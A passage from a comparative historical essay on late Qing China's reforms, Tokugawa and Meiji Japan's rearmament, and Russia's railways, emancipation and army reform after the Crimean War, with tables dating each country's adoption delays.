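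Political reform came only after another defeat. In 1898 the young Guangxu emperor announced sweeping changes, including a constitution, on the advice of the scholar Kang Youwei. Conservatives around Cixi ended the reforms with a coup after about a hundred days. Two years later the court backed the Boxers, a movement that attacked foreigners and Chinese Christians, and foreign armies occupied Beijing again. The defeat discredited the conservatives, and in January 1901 Cixi herself called for reforms, which historians call the New Policies.

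The court's reforms after 1900 went far beyond weapons. Haym and Motin describe a reorganization of the army in 1901, mostly on Western or Japanese lines. They also describe the work of Shen Jiaben, whom the court appointed in 1902 to revise the laws. Shen hoped that a Western-style legal system would persuade foreign powers to give up their citizens' exemption from Chinese courts. In 1905 the government abolished the Confucian civil service examinations, and in 1906 it replaced the six traditional ministries and promised a constitution. The foreign powers' peace terms required a regular foreign ministry, but nobody abroad had demanded a constitution. The court hoped that a parliament would strengthen the state, but it was wary of one that could limit the court's power.

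Fear of foreigners made these reforms urgent, but they were still hard to carry out. Provincial elites had owed their careers to the examinations, and once these were abolished they had less reason to please Beijing. A 1909 reform sent finance officials to the provinces to take control of revenue, but it was unfinished when revolution broke out in 1911.

### Failure or real capacity

Older accounts hold that Self-Strengthening failed because the court and its officials were too conservative. The American historian Mary Wright argued in the 1950s that Confucian ideology was incompatible with modernization. Hatano Yoshihiro, a Japanese historian, blamed a bureaucracy that rewarded officials generously for keeping things as they were. In a newer version of the argument, Haym and Motin say that China's leaders and officials took decades to doubt their institutions because centuries of dominance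 in Asia had given them every reason to trust those institutions.

Elman thinks the defeat of 1895 has distorted this picture. The biggest warship the Jiangnan Arsenal had built by 1872 had 26 guns and 1,800 horsepower. The largest wooden warships from Japan's main yard at Yokosuka, launched in 1887 and 1888, had 12 guns and 1,622 horsepower. Elman also summarizes research by Allen Fung, who argues that Chinese land forces were well equipped at the start of the war with Japan but lost because the Japanese were better trained and outnumbered them in the major battles. Another revisionist work, *A Proto-Developmental State?*, examines whether late Qing China was an early form of the state-led economies that East Asia later became famous for.

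Horsepower and guns, however, somewhat overstate China's progress. Its ships of the 1870s already lagged behind Europe's, and by 1894 Japan's fleet was newer and faster, with quicker-firing guns. The revisionists have a strong case that China could make modern weapons. It is less clear that this capacity was worth much to the court, which also needed trained officers and a unified command and had too little of either. A shortage of trained officers had also weakened Mahmud II's new army.

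Bo and colleagues test whether the arsenals helped civilian industry. They compare 1,432 counties between 1858 and 1937 and find that new civilian firms became 33.4 percent more common in a county after it got a munitions factory, relative to counties without one. The effect was small at first and became clear only after the 1890s, when the government let in foreign and private firms. In the 1933 industrial census, counties with 1 percent more military investment had about 0.6 percent more industrial output.

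Arsenals might have gone to places that would have prospered anyway. To address this, the economists use letters that the programme's main advocate at court had exchanged with governors before it began. Governors who discussed Western technology in these letters were more likely to build arsenals, for reasons that probably had little to do with local business prospects. The estimate based on the letters is close to the original one. It could still overstate the arsenals' effect, because a governor who liked Western technology may also have opened mines or schools, which would have helped industry without any arsenal.

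The Qing arsenals built industrial capacity by training technicians, buying local materials and attracting banks. But for thirty years the court's restrictions on private firms kept most of that capacity from spreading, and industry still produced only about 3 percent of China's national income in 1933.

### Two sets of delays

Weapons and railways need separate dates, because the court treated them so differently. The table counts both from the occupation of Beijing in 1860.

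| | Weapons | Railways |
|---|---|---|
| Proven use abroad | 1840, British steamships and guns off China's coast | 1830, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway |
| Shock | 1860 | 1860 |
| Lasting decision | 1861, the first arsenal | 1889, approval of the Hankou line |
| Use on a scale that matters | 1867, steady output at Jiangnan | 1906, trains from Beijing to Hankou |
| Waiting time | 20 years | 30 years |
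| Decision delay | 1 year | 29 years |
| Building time | 6 years | 17 years |

Dating the shock to 1842 would cut the waiting time for weapons to 2 years and raise the decision delay to 19 years. The building time of 6 years is also a low figure, because although the arsenals could supply an army fighting rebels by 1867, China had no fleet that could hope to fight a foreign navy until the 1880s.

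The least certain date for railways is 1889, when the court accepted them in principle. It never reversed that decision, but the government built so little over the next six years that one could fairly date the real commitment to 1895. The decision delay would then be 35 years and the building time 11. One could also treat Japan's defeat of China in 1895 as the shock, but the court had accepted railways six years earlier. The defeat mattered because it led the court to borrow the money and build them, and because foreign powers used China's weakness to build their own.

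## Japan: firearms under the Tokugawa and rearmament after 1853

Japan's rulers began to rearm without first losing a war, whereas the Qing court founded its first modern arsenal only after foreign troops had occupied Beijing. Within months of Commodore Perry's American squadron arriving in 1853, the Tokugawa shogunate ended its ban on large ships and ordered modern cannon. Rearmament then helped to bring down the shogunate, and the men who overthrew it in 1868 finished rearming the country.

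### What the shoguns restricted

Tokugawa Ieyasu, the first Tokugawa shogun, won power at the battle of Sekigahara in 1600. He let many of the lords he had defeated keep their domains, including the Mōri of Chōshū and the Shimazu of Satsuma in the far west. Most of the restrictions he and his successors imposed make sense as ways to stop such lords from rearming.

Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, describes how the shogunate controlled gunmakers. In 1607 it made Nagahama, a town east of Kyoto, the only authorized centre for making guns and gunpowder. Gunsmiths there could not travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first reporting to Edo. When orders fell and some gunsmiths left, Ieyasu appointed a magistrate to keep the rest in place and paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not. Despite the monopoly, the port of Sakai went on making guns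 in large numbers.

Commoners faced separate rules. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan shortly before Ieyasu took over, ordered peasants in 1588 to hand in their swords, bows, spears and guns. From 1657, villagers in the region around Edo could keep guns mainly for hunting or scaring animals away from crops, and in the 1680s Shogun Tsunayoshi extended similar controls to the whole country.

The shogunate also closed the sea route to foreign weapons. It began limiting the construction of ocean-going ships in the early seventeenth century and expelled the Portuguese in 1639. After that it allowed only the Dutch, among Europeans, to trade, and from 1641 it confined them to Dejima, an artificial islet at Nagasaki. From 1635 it also required each lord to spend every other year in Edo and leave his wife and heir there as hostages. The journeys and the second household used up money that he might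 have spent on troops.

### Why the restrictions cost so little

Japan had taken up guns quickly when its lords were fighting each other. In *Guns and Government*, Morillo (1995) treats Japan from 1477 to 1600 as a group of independent states, much like Europe at the time, in which any lord who fell behind could lose everything. Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. When Hideyoshi invaded Korea in 1592, gunners made up about 30 percent of Japanese forces. Morillo argues that the lords had built stronger governments before 1543, which let them assemble and drill the large infantry forces that made guns effective.

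Peace removed most of the reason to improve these weapons. Ieyasu destroyed his last rivals in 1615, and after a rebellion at Shimabara in 1637–38 Japan had no serious civil war until the 1860s. It also fought no foreign war between the 1590s and the nineteenth century. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, blocking a technology makes a ruler less safe only if somebody might invade, and for two centuries an invasion looked unlikely. The lords, too, lost little by keeping old matchlocks, as long as the shogun held their neighbours to the same rules.

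Gun production eventually collapsed. Sakai's smiths made 3,883 guns in 1653, but by about 1700 their annual output had fallen to around 500, or to fewer than 50 by another figure that Galindo García quotes. For Nagahama, he gives 387 guns between 1625 and 1673. That would be about eight a year for more than forty families of gunsmiths, so 387 may be a yearly figure rather than a total.

### Whether Japan gave up the gun

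Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made this decline famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two centuries after 1637 and went back to the sword. Kirkus Reviews (1979) described the guns as "in effect abolished" without any formal ban. Perrin wanted to show that a country can give up a dangerous technology and live well. The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but did not see how it proved Perrin's further claim that a country can be prosperous and civilized without economic growth.

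Historians of Japan have rejected the central claim since the 1980s. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarizes their findings, which come largely from domain records. Villagers in the main districts of the Kumamoto domain owned 2,173 guns in 1641. On Shiiba mountain in the south, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number had risen to 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the samurai only 200. Galindo García quotes an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation during the Tokugawa period, most of them older weapons that still worked.

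Many of these guns were farm tools. Of 1,040 that inspectors examined in Matsumoto, 439 were for frightening animals off crops, 87 were for hunting and only 14 were for self-defence. The inspectors confiscated the other 500. A villager usually borrowed his gun from the lord under a licence, and his neighbours had a say in whether he kept it. Enomoto describes one man who asked to renew his licence, but the village thought him selfish and his gun went to somebody more trustworthy.

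Villagers rarely used these weapons against people. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to kill everyone in any village that fought over land or water with guns, bows or spears. During protests, villagers fired guns as signals but avoided shooting at their lords' men, and the lords generally held their fire too. Enomoto attributes this restraint to an informal agreement between lords and villagers as well as to fear of punishment.

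Samurai kept their guns as well. Lauro (2012) shows in *Displaying authority* that the shoguns' arsenals kept growing and that guns appeared in weddings, funerals and New Year ceremonies. Shooting became a respectable martial art, and eight schools produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621 alone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that samurai despised the gun as a coward's weapon.

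Only a much weaker version of Perrin's argument holds, which is that Japan kept its guns but stopped developing them for war. The Japanese had known of flintlocks since 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to Shogun Yoshimune in 1721, but they remained gifts and curiosities in Japan while European armies adopted them as standard. The shogunate's controls probably contributed, since gunsmiths needed permission for each sale, and those in some centres could not take private orders until the 1730s or 1740s. But farmers who used guns to scare boars and lords who displayed them on parade did not need better ones. As with Ottoman printing, low demand could have produced much of the same result without any restriction. Stagnation is also much weaker evidence than abolition would be that a society can hold out against a useful weapon, because guns were no longer very useful in a country at peace.

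### Learning from China's defeat

Some Japanese began to rearm more than a decade before Perry arrived. The Dutch supplied the shogunate with foreign news, and from 1840 they sent special reports that at first dealt only with the Opium War, according to the University of Tokyo's *Tell us of the Opium War* (2013). The shogunate therefore learned of Britain's attack on China almost as soon as the fighting began, and within a few years it knew that China had lost.

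The shogunate's clearest response was to avoid giving Britain a reason to attack. An order of 1825 had told coastal officials that if any foreign ship came near, "all persons on hand should fire on and drive it off" (translation in Macmillan's *An Edict of Expulsion, 1825*). In 1842 the shogunate replaced this with an order to give such ships firewood and water and send them away. It did not reconsider its trade restrictions, and in 1844 it rejected the Dutch king's written recommendation to open the country.

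Takashima Shūhan wanted a military response. He was a Nagasaki official who had bought guns from the Dutch, learned to make them and founded a gunnery school in 1834. Dutch representatives reported the outbreak of war in the seventh month of 1840, and according to SamuraiWiki's *1840*, he sent the shogunate a proposal on making and using artillery in the ninth. In June 1841 he demonstrated Western guns and drill on a field north of Edo. Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, writes in his lecture notes that Japanese gunners had trained as individual marksmen, whereas Takashima taught musketeers to fight in ranks alongside cavalry and artillery.

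The shogunate arrested him the following year. MLIT's *Takashima-Style Cannon*, a heritage text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry, says he was arrested for advocating Western technology and held until 1853. The shogunate had relaxed its expulsion order because it feared Western guns, but it still imprisoned its leading expert on them.

The Saga domain in western Japan, which guarded Nagasaki harbour, went further. In 1808 the British frigate *Phaeton* had entered the harbour disguised as a Dutch ship. A branch of Saga's ruling family at Takeo was already experimenting with Western gunnery, and according to Takeo City, a test firing in 1840 persuaded the lord of Saga, Nabeshima Naomasa, to adopt it. Saga Museum's *Guarding Nagasaki Harbor and the Sign of Saga Domain's Modernization* attributes the next step, Japan's first reverberatory furnace, to the *Phaeton* incident and the Opium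 War.

A reverberatory furnace burns its fuel in a separate chamber and reflects the heat down from the roof, so the iron melts without touching the fuel. Saga built one in 1850 using translated Dutch manuals. The domain brought in swordsmiths and metal casters regardless of social rank, according to Saga Museum's *Picture of the Tsuiji reverberatory furnace*, but at first they could not melt the iron properly. In 1852 they produced a Western-style iron cannon, which the National Diet Library's *NABESHIMA Naomasa* calls the first in Japan.

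Haym and Motin would expect Japan to learn quickly, because it had lived in China's shadow for centuries and its elites had less reason to think their own methods were the best. That may be part of it, but the shogunate had much the same history as Saga and did far less. The people who acted first in the 1840s mostly lived or worked around Nagasaki, where they could see foreign ships and buy Dutch books. Exposure to the danger seems to have mattered at least as much as a general sense of weakness.

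### Rearmament after Perry

Perry's ships entered Edo Bay in July 1853, and a Russian squadron reached Nagasaki the next month. Perry delivered a letter demanding trade and better treatment for sailors, then returned for an answer in early 1854 with a larger squadron. He fought no battle, but the shogunate opened two ports that year and signed wider trade treaties with five powers in 1858.

The shogunate reacted at once to Perry's first visit. It decided to build gun batteries in Edo Bay and ordered the cannon from Saga domain, which built a second furnace and planned to make 50 guns, according to Saga Museum's *Arrival of the Black Ships and the Modernization of Saga Domain*. The shogunate also freed Takashima and made him a military instructor in 1856. It repealed the ban on large ships, which it had imposed to keep the lords weak at sea.

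Repealing the ban was obviously risky because it let the domains arm themselves, and the strongest of them were the shogunate's old enemies. Any gun that could defend Satsuma or Chōshū from a foreign fleet could also help those domains fight the shogun. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, adoption destroyed much of the incumbent's advantage. The shogunate had to accept this because it could not afford to defend a long coastline by itself. Tokugawa Nariaki, a senior lord of the ruling family, tried to raise money for rearmament and failed.

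Chōshū started early, sending four retainers to Saga in 1855 to learn how to build a furnace, according to another MLIT heritage text. That year the shogunate planned to make 10,000 muskets at an armoury in Edo, and gunnery teachers working under contract made 8,000 in 1861. These were copies of a smoothbore Dutch model of 1845. Western armies were by then switching to Minié rifles, whose grooved barrels spin the bullet and keep it on course. Hoya reproduces a test from a nineteenth-century gun manual in which twenty men each fired ten shots from each distance at a target 6 feet high and 20 feet wide.

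| Distance (yards) | Hits with smooth-barrelled muskets | Hits with Minié rifles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| 200 | 42.5% | 80% |
| 300 | 16% | 55% |
| 400 | 4.5% | 52.5% |

At 400 yards, riflemen could hit a massed unit more than ten times as often as musketeers could. Egawa, a shogunate magistrate who led a force of peasant riflemen, obtained American rifles and in 1861 planned to make 2,000 copies, a small number for a whole army.

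### Rivalry among the domains

Many samurai in the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū wanted to expel the foreigners by force. After Satsuma retainers killed a British merchant in 1862, a British squadron bombarded the domain's capital, Kagoshima, in August 1863. Chōshū fired on foreign ships in the Shimonoseki strait from June 1863, and in September 1864 British, French, Dutch and American warships destroyed its batteries. Leaders in both domains concluded that they could not expel the foreigners with the weapons they had, and bought more weapons from foreign merchants.

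The bombardments were the only real defeats that foreign forces inflicted on Japan in this period, and they hit two domains rather than the central government. They cannot have begun the rearmament, since Chōshū had sent men to Saga nine years before Shimonoseki. They probably did more to discredit the idea of fighting the West immediately, which freed both domains to concentrate on opposing the shogunate.

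The shogunate also reorganized its army between 1862 and 1867. It recruited men from the lands it ruled directly, broke up many of its old retainer units and converted the rest to rifles. Conscripts eventually made up half of its forces. After 1865 it brought in foreign instruction and imported machinery for an armoury. Hoya points out that reform on this scale threatened the samurai's existence as a class, because the government no longer needed hereditary warriors with their own followers.

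Chōshū had changed faster. In 1866 the shogunate sent an army against it and lost. A samurai from the Kaga domain who watched the fighting at Kokura that September described Chōshū soldiers running forward together, scattering to find cover, and showing their faces only to fire or crawl ahead. They carried new breech-loading guns and no spears.

Satsuma, which had secretly allied with Chōshū, refused to join the shogunate's campaign. Hoya's list of Satsuma's gun purchases through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868 adds up to 6,598 guns. Muzzle-loading short Enfield rifles cost about 13 gold ryō each, and breech-loading Sniders cost twice as much. Muzzle-loaders remained common because Japanese workshops could not make breech-loaders, and an army that used breech-loaders depended on imported ammunition.

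The new weapons also reduced the value of a samurai's training. At a contest before the lord of Satsuma in 1865, a matchlock master and his best pupils fired repeatedly at a metal target 200 yards away. They mostly missed, and their few hits left faint white marks. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loader then sent every bullet halfway through the metal.

Rivalry at home seems to have sped up rearmament more than the foreign threat did on its own. In the nine years after Perry's first visit, the shogunate made cannon and old-fashioned muskets but largely kept its army's existing organization. It rebuilt the army over the next five years. The end of the American Civil War in 1865 also helped by putting large numbers of used rifles on the market. But cheap rifles do not explain why the shogunate was willing to break up its own retainers' units, which it had begun to do before that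 war ended.

### The new government finishes the reforms

In January 1868 troops from Satsuma, Chōshū and their allies defeated a larger shogunal army south of Kyoto. Fighting continued in the north until 1869. The new government, which ruled in the name of the young Meiji emperor, told the domains joining its campaign to send only rifle and artillery units and to leave their spare armour at home. Older customs took longer to disappear. Hoya quotes the diary of a rifleman who shot an enemy scout and took his head as a trophy.

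*Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (2024) argues that military reform and new weapons helped speed the shogunate's collapse and shaped the state that replaced it. The shogun's fate fits the danger in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a ruler who adopts a technology becomes easier to remove. But refusing modern guns might not have kept him in power. Satsuma and Chōshū had been hard to police even before 1853, and a shogunate without such guns would have been an easier target for them and for foreign fleets.

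The new leaders were mostly middle- and lower-ranking samurai from the victorious domains, and they had less stake in hereditary rank than the shogun had. They abolished the domains in 1871 and opened the first railway, from Tokyo to Yokohama, in 1872. In 1873 they introduced conscription for men of all classes. In 1876 they replaced the samurai's stipends with government bonds and banned them from wearing swords in public. Enomoto notes that samurai could still own swords, so the ban removed only a mark of rank.

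The largest samurai revolt broke out in Satsuma in 1877 under Saigō Takamori, who had commanded the new government's troops in 1868. The conscript army took more than seven months to defeat him. The Meiji government had its new army in place before the samurai rebelled in large numbers, whereas Mahmud II had to destroy the janissaries before he could build a replacement.

No foreign power conquered any part of Japan or tried to overthrow its government, though the treaties limited Japan's control over tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. Japan is an awkward example of successful defensive modernization because the country stayed independent, but the Tokugawa regime, which had begun modernizing in response to the foreign threat, did not survive.

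### Dating the delays

Japan adopted weapons long before it adopted the kind of army that made the best use of them, so each needs its own dates.

| | Modern guns and ships | Conscript army |
|---|---|---|
| Proven use abroad | 1840, British ships and guns off China's coast | 1793, mass conscription in France |
| Shock | 1853 | 1853 |
| Lasting decision | 1853, the ship ban ends and Saga receives its order | 1873, the conscription law |
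| Use on a scale that matters | 1868, riflemen decide the civil war | 1877, conscripts defeat Satsuma |
| Waiting time | 13 years | 60 years |
| Decision delay | Less than 1 year | 20 years |
| Building time | 15 years | 4 years |

The waiting time for weapons depends heavily on the starting point. Most European infantry carried flintlocks by about 1700, and counting from then would raise the waiting time from 13 years to around 150. One could also treat the news of the Opium War in 1840 as the shock. The waiting time would then be zero, but the decision delay would be 13 years, because the shogunate's main response to the news was to treat foreign ships more politely.

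Four years is too short an estimate of the conscript army's building time, because many of its officers and methods came from forces that the shogunate and the domains had trained in the 1860s. If we treat the shogunate's recruitment of commoners in 1862 as the lasting decision, the decision delay falls to 9 years and the building time rises to 15. The later decision date is better, because the new government won the war of 1868 largely with samurai from the domains and had to decide afresh whether to arm commoners.

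## Russia: railways and army reform after the Crimean War

Russia's Romanov dynasty survived its defeat in the Crimean War, whereas Japan's shogunate fell before it had finished rearming the country. Alexander II, who took the throne during the war, freed the serfs, expanded the railways and rebuilt the army. Acemoglu and Robinson see the defeat as the moment when a regime that had blocked railways out of fear changed its mind. Their account fits serfdom well, but it fits railways badly because Alexander's father, Nicholas I, had ordered a major line in 1842 against his ministers' advice.

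### Nicholas I and the first railways

According to Acemoglu and Robinson, Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I (1825–1855). They quote the economic historian Paul Gregory, who writes that the state feared industry would gather revolutionary workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. They also quote Count Kankrin, the finance minister, who rejected railways for encouraging "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age".

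The count of one line is wrong.

| Line | Opened | Length | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo and Pavlovsk | 1837 | 27 km | A private company |
| Warsaw to the Austrian border, for Vienna | 1845–48 | 328 km | A private company until it went bankrupt in 1843, then the state |
| St Petersburg to Moscow | 1851 | 650 km | The state |

In 1851 Nicholas also ordered surveys for a line from St Petersburg to Warsaw. *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role* (Kolpakov, 2021) puts the total length of railway at the end of his reign at 980 versts, or about 1,045 kilometres. This was 1.5 percent of the world's track, so Russia was slow to build. But Acemoglu and Robinson's figure holds only if one leaves out Poland and dismisses the Tsarskoye Selo line as an excursion railway.

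According to Kolpakov, Franz von Gerstner, an engineer from Vienna, proposed a network in January 1835 linking St Petersburg, Moscow and Kazan, with a branch to a southern port. In return he wanted a 20-year monopoly on building railways in Russia, free state land, the right to set fares and permanent ownership of the lines. Count Toll, who ran the transport department, told Nicholas that his officials had already rejected railways because Russia had long waterways and a harsh climate. Two weeks later Toll's commission reported that the climate was no obstacle.

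Nicholas then put the question to a committee of senior ministers, where Kankrin led the opposition. Kankrin calculated that railways would not carry goods cheaply enough to be worthwhile. He also argued that locomotives would use up the forests and that peasants who worked as carters would lose income and grow restless. He saw no military benefit either, since moving troops would take a huge number of wagons that would be useless in peacetime. *The Beginnings of Railways in Russia* adds, citing the railway historian J. N. Westwood, that Kankrin thought the capital would do more good in agriculture.

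Kankrin had reason to worry about money. The government had borrowed abroad to pay for a war with the Ottomans in 1828 and again after the Polish uprising of 1831. Between 1826 and 1833 the treasury's debt to the state Loan Bank rose from 19.2 million to 54 million roubles.

The committee turned down Gerstner's monopoly but let him build the short line to Tsarskoye Selo. That line cost so much that the ministers became more sceptical of railways. They argued that a country with one harvest a year needed cheap transport, not fast transport. Nicholas sent two engineers to the United States for a year, and they came back in favour of railways. The Committee of Ministers still voted by a large majority against a line from St Petersburg to Moscow. On 1 February 1842 Nicholas overruled the ministers and ordered construction at the state's expense.

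In *On the formation of the phenomenon of the economic lag of Russia* (2021), Nefedov describes the whole policy as a conflict between the emperor's strategic aims and his ministers' concern about cost. He finds no evidence that the nobility's opposition held back industry. According to a summary in The Worthy House's *Russia Enters the Railway Age* (2025), Richard Haywood's history of the Moscow line also presents Nicholas's Russia as more open to modernization than its reputation suggests.

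Political fear played some part in Kankrin's opposition to railways. He worried about unemployed carters, as opponents of railways in China later did, and his remark about travel shows that he disliked people moving around. But most of his case was about cost. More importantly, the ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model blocks a technology because he fears losing his throne, whereas the tsar wanted railways. They themselves note that nobody could make policy without the tsar's agreement.

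They could reply that Nicholas took seven years to decide and then built only one trunk line. Nefedov attributes the slow pace largely to officials who kept private investors out because they wanted the savings in state banks to remain available for foreign policy. The officials also pointed to the British railway companies that had collapsed after a speculative boom. Keeping investors out was a harmful restriction, but its main purpose was to protect the government's finances.

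Serfdom is a better example of a ruler afraid of change. In March 1842, two months after ordering the Moscow railway, Nicholas told his Council of State that serfdom was an evil but that touching it then would be even worse.

### Why Russia lost in Crimea

British and French troops landed in Crimea in September 1854 and took the main part of Sevastopol, Russia's naval base there, a year later. The nearest Russian railway ended at Moscow, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Carts had to bring food and ammunition the rest of the way over roads that turned to mud in spring and autumn, and the draught animals needed fodder too. The allies supplied their armies by sea, and in 1855 the British built a short railway from their harbour to the siege lines.

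Most Russian infantry still carried smoothbore muskets, while most of the British and many of the French had Minié rifles, which hit their targets far more often at long range. Russian soldiers therefore came under accurate fire long before they could return it.

Russia had more than a million men under arms, but most of them were guarding the Baltic coast, Poland and the Austrian border. It could not easily raise more trained men, because conscripts served for up to 25 years and few returned home young enough to be useful in a later war. The government had started sending some long-serving soldiers home on leave in the 1830s, but this gave it only a small reserve, so it had to fill the gaps with raw recruits and militia.

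### The railway programme of 1857

The defeat changed how Russia paid for railways more than it changed its rulers' views on whether they needed them. Nicholas had insisted on keeping the Moscow line in government hands, and Kankrin had tried to avoid foreign loans. In January 1857 Alexander II approved a new railway company whose founders included bankers from Paris, London, Amsterdam and Berlin. The company agreed to build about 4,000 kilometres of track, including a line from Moscow to Crimea, and the government guaranteed investors a 5 percent return.

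The company soon ran short of money. By 1862 it had finished the lines to Warsaw and Nizhny Novgorod, but it abandoned the line to Crimea. Trains did not reach Sevastopol until 1875, almost twenty years after the war ended.

| Year | Approximate length of track (km) |
|---|---|
| 1838 | 27 |
| 1855 | 1,045 |
| 1860 | 1,600 |
| 1870 | 10,700 |
| 1880 | 22,900 |
| 1890 | 30,600 |

Russia built few railways in the first few years after the defeat. The network grew quickly only from the second half of the 1860s, when private companies built most of it with state guarantees.

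### Why the army's needs led to emancipation

Peter I had responded to an earlier defeat by relying more heavily on serfdom. In November 1700 a much smaller Swedish army routed his forces at Narva, on the Baltic, and captured most of his artillery. He had already begun to raise new regiments, and he sped this up after the defeat. From 1705 he ordered groups of households to supply recruits, who served for life. Serfdom suited this system because the state could make landlords and village communities hand over the men. In 1709 Peter destroyed the Swedish army at Poltava. A later government cut the term of service to 25 years, but the army that lost in Crimea still resembled Peter's.

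By 1856 Russia needed a different kind of army. *Projects for the Reorganization of the Russian Army Administration* examines plans that Generals Ridiger, Glinka and Dmitry Milyutin submitted to Alexander II in 1855 and 1856. Milyutin wanted a smaller peacetime army and a large reserve of trained men to call up in war. This required short terms of service, so that many young men could train and then return home.

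Suppose the army keeps 600,000 men in peacetime and nobody dies or deserts. If men serve for 25 years, the army needs 24,000 recruits a year and has no reserve. If they serve for six years and then spend nine in the reserve, it needs 100,000 recruits a year and can call up another 900,000 men when war breaks out.

Serfdom made it hard to send soldiers home after a short period of service, because a serf became legally free when he joined the army. This mattered little to landlords while the army took few men and kept them until middle age. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, calculate that 43 percent of the rural population of European Russia were privately owned serfs in 1858. If recruits came from all groups equally, the long-service army in the example would take about 10,000 serfs a year from their landlords, and the short-service army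 would take 43,000. The government could let these men stay free, which would gradually abolish serfdom without compensating the landlords, or return them to their masters, which would leave the villages with many angry men trained to use rifles.

The army could in principle have recruited only state peasants, who lived on government land and made up 40 percent of the rural population. That would have placed the whole burden on them and left the rest untrained. Short service was therefore very hard to combine with serfdom, though perhaps not impossible.

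This argument's influence on Alexander is less certain. Harihareswara's (2001) student notes from a history course summarize it, but the professor, Zelnik, warned his class not to treat it as the only reason for emancipation. Alexander gave a different reason in March 1856, when he told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait until it began to abolish itself from below. He seems to have feared a peasant revolt as well as another military defeat.

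### Milyutin's army

Alexander freed the serfs in February 1861, but the army had changed little by then. *From the Crimean War to Military Reforms* (Volodin and Yudin, 2023) describes the years from 1856 to 1862 as a period of "slippage" and attributes this to lack of money and rivalries within the administration. The War Ministry gradually pushed its competitors aside, which gave Milyutin a strong position when he became war minister in November 1861.

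Milyutin divided the country into military districts so that local commanders could manage troops and supplies without waiting for St Petersburg. He also improved officer training and introduced breech-loading rifles. Coggle's *Military reforms 1861-1881*, an unsigned study chart, puts the reserves at about 220,000 men in 1862 and more than 550,000 in 1870. If that is roughly right, Milyutin had built much of the reserve before the conscription law.

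That law came in January 1874 and made men of every class liable for service at 21, with a lottery to choose who served. The standard term was six years in the ranks and nine in the reserve, but educated men served less. Nobles had objected to losing their exemption, but Prussia's defeat of France in 1870–71 with an army of short-service conscripts strengthened Milyutin's case. Markevich and Zhuravskaya report that the army drafted about 27 percent of each age group in the law's first decade.

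The Russian army showed some improvement in the war of 1877–78 against the Ottomans. Russia called up its reserves, crossed the Danube and had troops close to Istanbul by early 1878. But three costly assaults on Plevna, a fortified town in Bulgaria, failed, and the army took it only after a long siege. The war was also a poor test of the new system because the conscription law was only three years old, and most reservists had trained under earlier rules. Russia had also beaten Ottoman armies in the Crimean War, and the new war did not test whether the reformed army could defeat Britain and France. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878 the other powers made Russia give up most of its gains, as Simpson and Jones note in their chronology.

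### What emancipation did for the economy

Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimate the economic effect of emancipation by comparing 46 provinces before and after 1861. Serfs' share of the rural population ranged from almost zero to 83 percent across provinces. If emancipation raised output, output should have increased more after 1861 in provinces with many serfs than in provinces with few, after allowing for each province's existing trend.

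The American Economic Association's *This land is my land* (2018), a summary of the published study, puts the gain from emancipating the serfs at 17.7 percent of Russia's GDP, with agriculture up 16 percent and industry up 37 percent. Men born to former serf families after emancipation were 0.78 centimetres taller than they would otherwise have been, which suggests they ate better as children.

The economists' main explanation is that serfs had been afraid to produce more. A family that harvested ten extra sacks of grain risked owing ten more the next year, because the landlord could raise its dues. Emancipation fixed the dues at once, and three-quarters of the gain in farm productivity came within a decade. The land reform that followed cancelled almost half of that gain. Peasants had to buy their land through village communes, mostly with 49-year state loans, and many communes periodically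 redistributed the plots, so a family that improved its land might lose it.

The 2017 draft also estimates that Russia would have been about 50 percent richer by 1913 if it had freed the serfs in 1820, when Alexander I was considering it. This figure depends on strong assumptions and is probably too high, since the draft's estimates of the gains in industrial output (48 percent) and height (1.35 centimetres) are both well above the published results. Even so, Russia's rulers evidently gave up a good deal of output by keeping serfdom, as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect of a regime that feared change.

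### Whether defeat caused the reforms

Historians long agreed that humiliation in Crimea led directly to emancipation and the reforms that followed. Markevich and Zhuravskaya also treat the defeat as an outside shock that triggered the abolition of serfdom. The timing supports this view. Officials had discussed abolition since the late eighteenth century, but the government did not seriously attempt it until after 1856, except in the Baltic provinces, where landlords' serfs gained their freedom between 1816 and 1819.

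The rival view is that the war hastened a change that was already coming. The historian David Moon points out that Nicholas and several of his senior advisers knew how strong the case against serfdom was. Nicholas had set up a series of secret committees on the peasants and reformed the administration of the state peasants in the late 1830s. Moon doubts that any single factor explains Alexander's decision, but thinks the defeat finally convinced him.

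Nicholas died in early 1855, before the war ended, so the change of ruler could also explain emancipation. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a new ruler adopts what his predecessor refused even without a foreign threat. However, Alexander had defended the landowners' interests on his father's committees in the 1840s, so his accession alone is unlikely to explain his change of mind. Moon's position seems the most convincing. Half a century of discussion had produced little, which suggests the government needed a shock to act. But the earlier plans and trained officials help explain how it could free more than 20 million people within five years of the peace.

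The case that defeat forced Russia to change is weaker for railways. Nicholas I had chosen to build the Moscow and Warsaw lines before the war, and Russia would probably have kept building without the defeat, though perhaps more slowly and with less foreign money.

### Dating the delays

The railway dates below refer to a national network, because the first lines came before the war.

| | Railway network | Short-service army with reserves |
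|---|---|---|
| Proven use abroad | 1830, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway | 1813, Prussia's war against Napoleon |
| Shock | 1856 | 1856 |
| Lasting decision | 1857, the foreign-financed programme | 1874, the conscription law |
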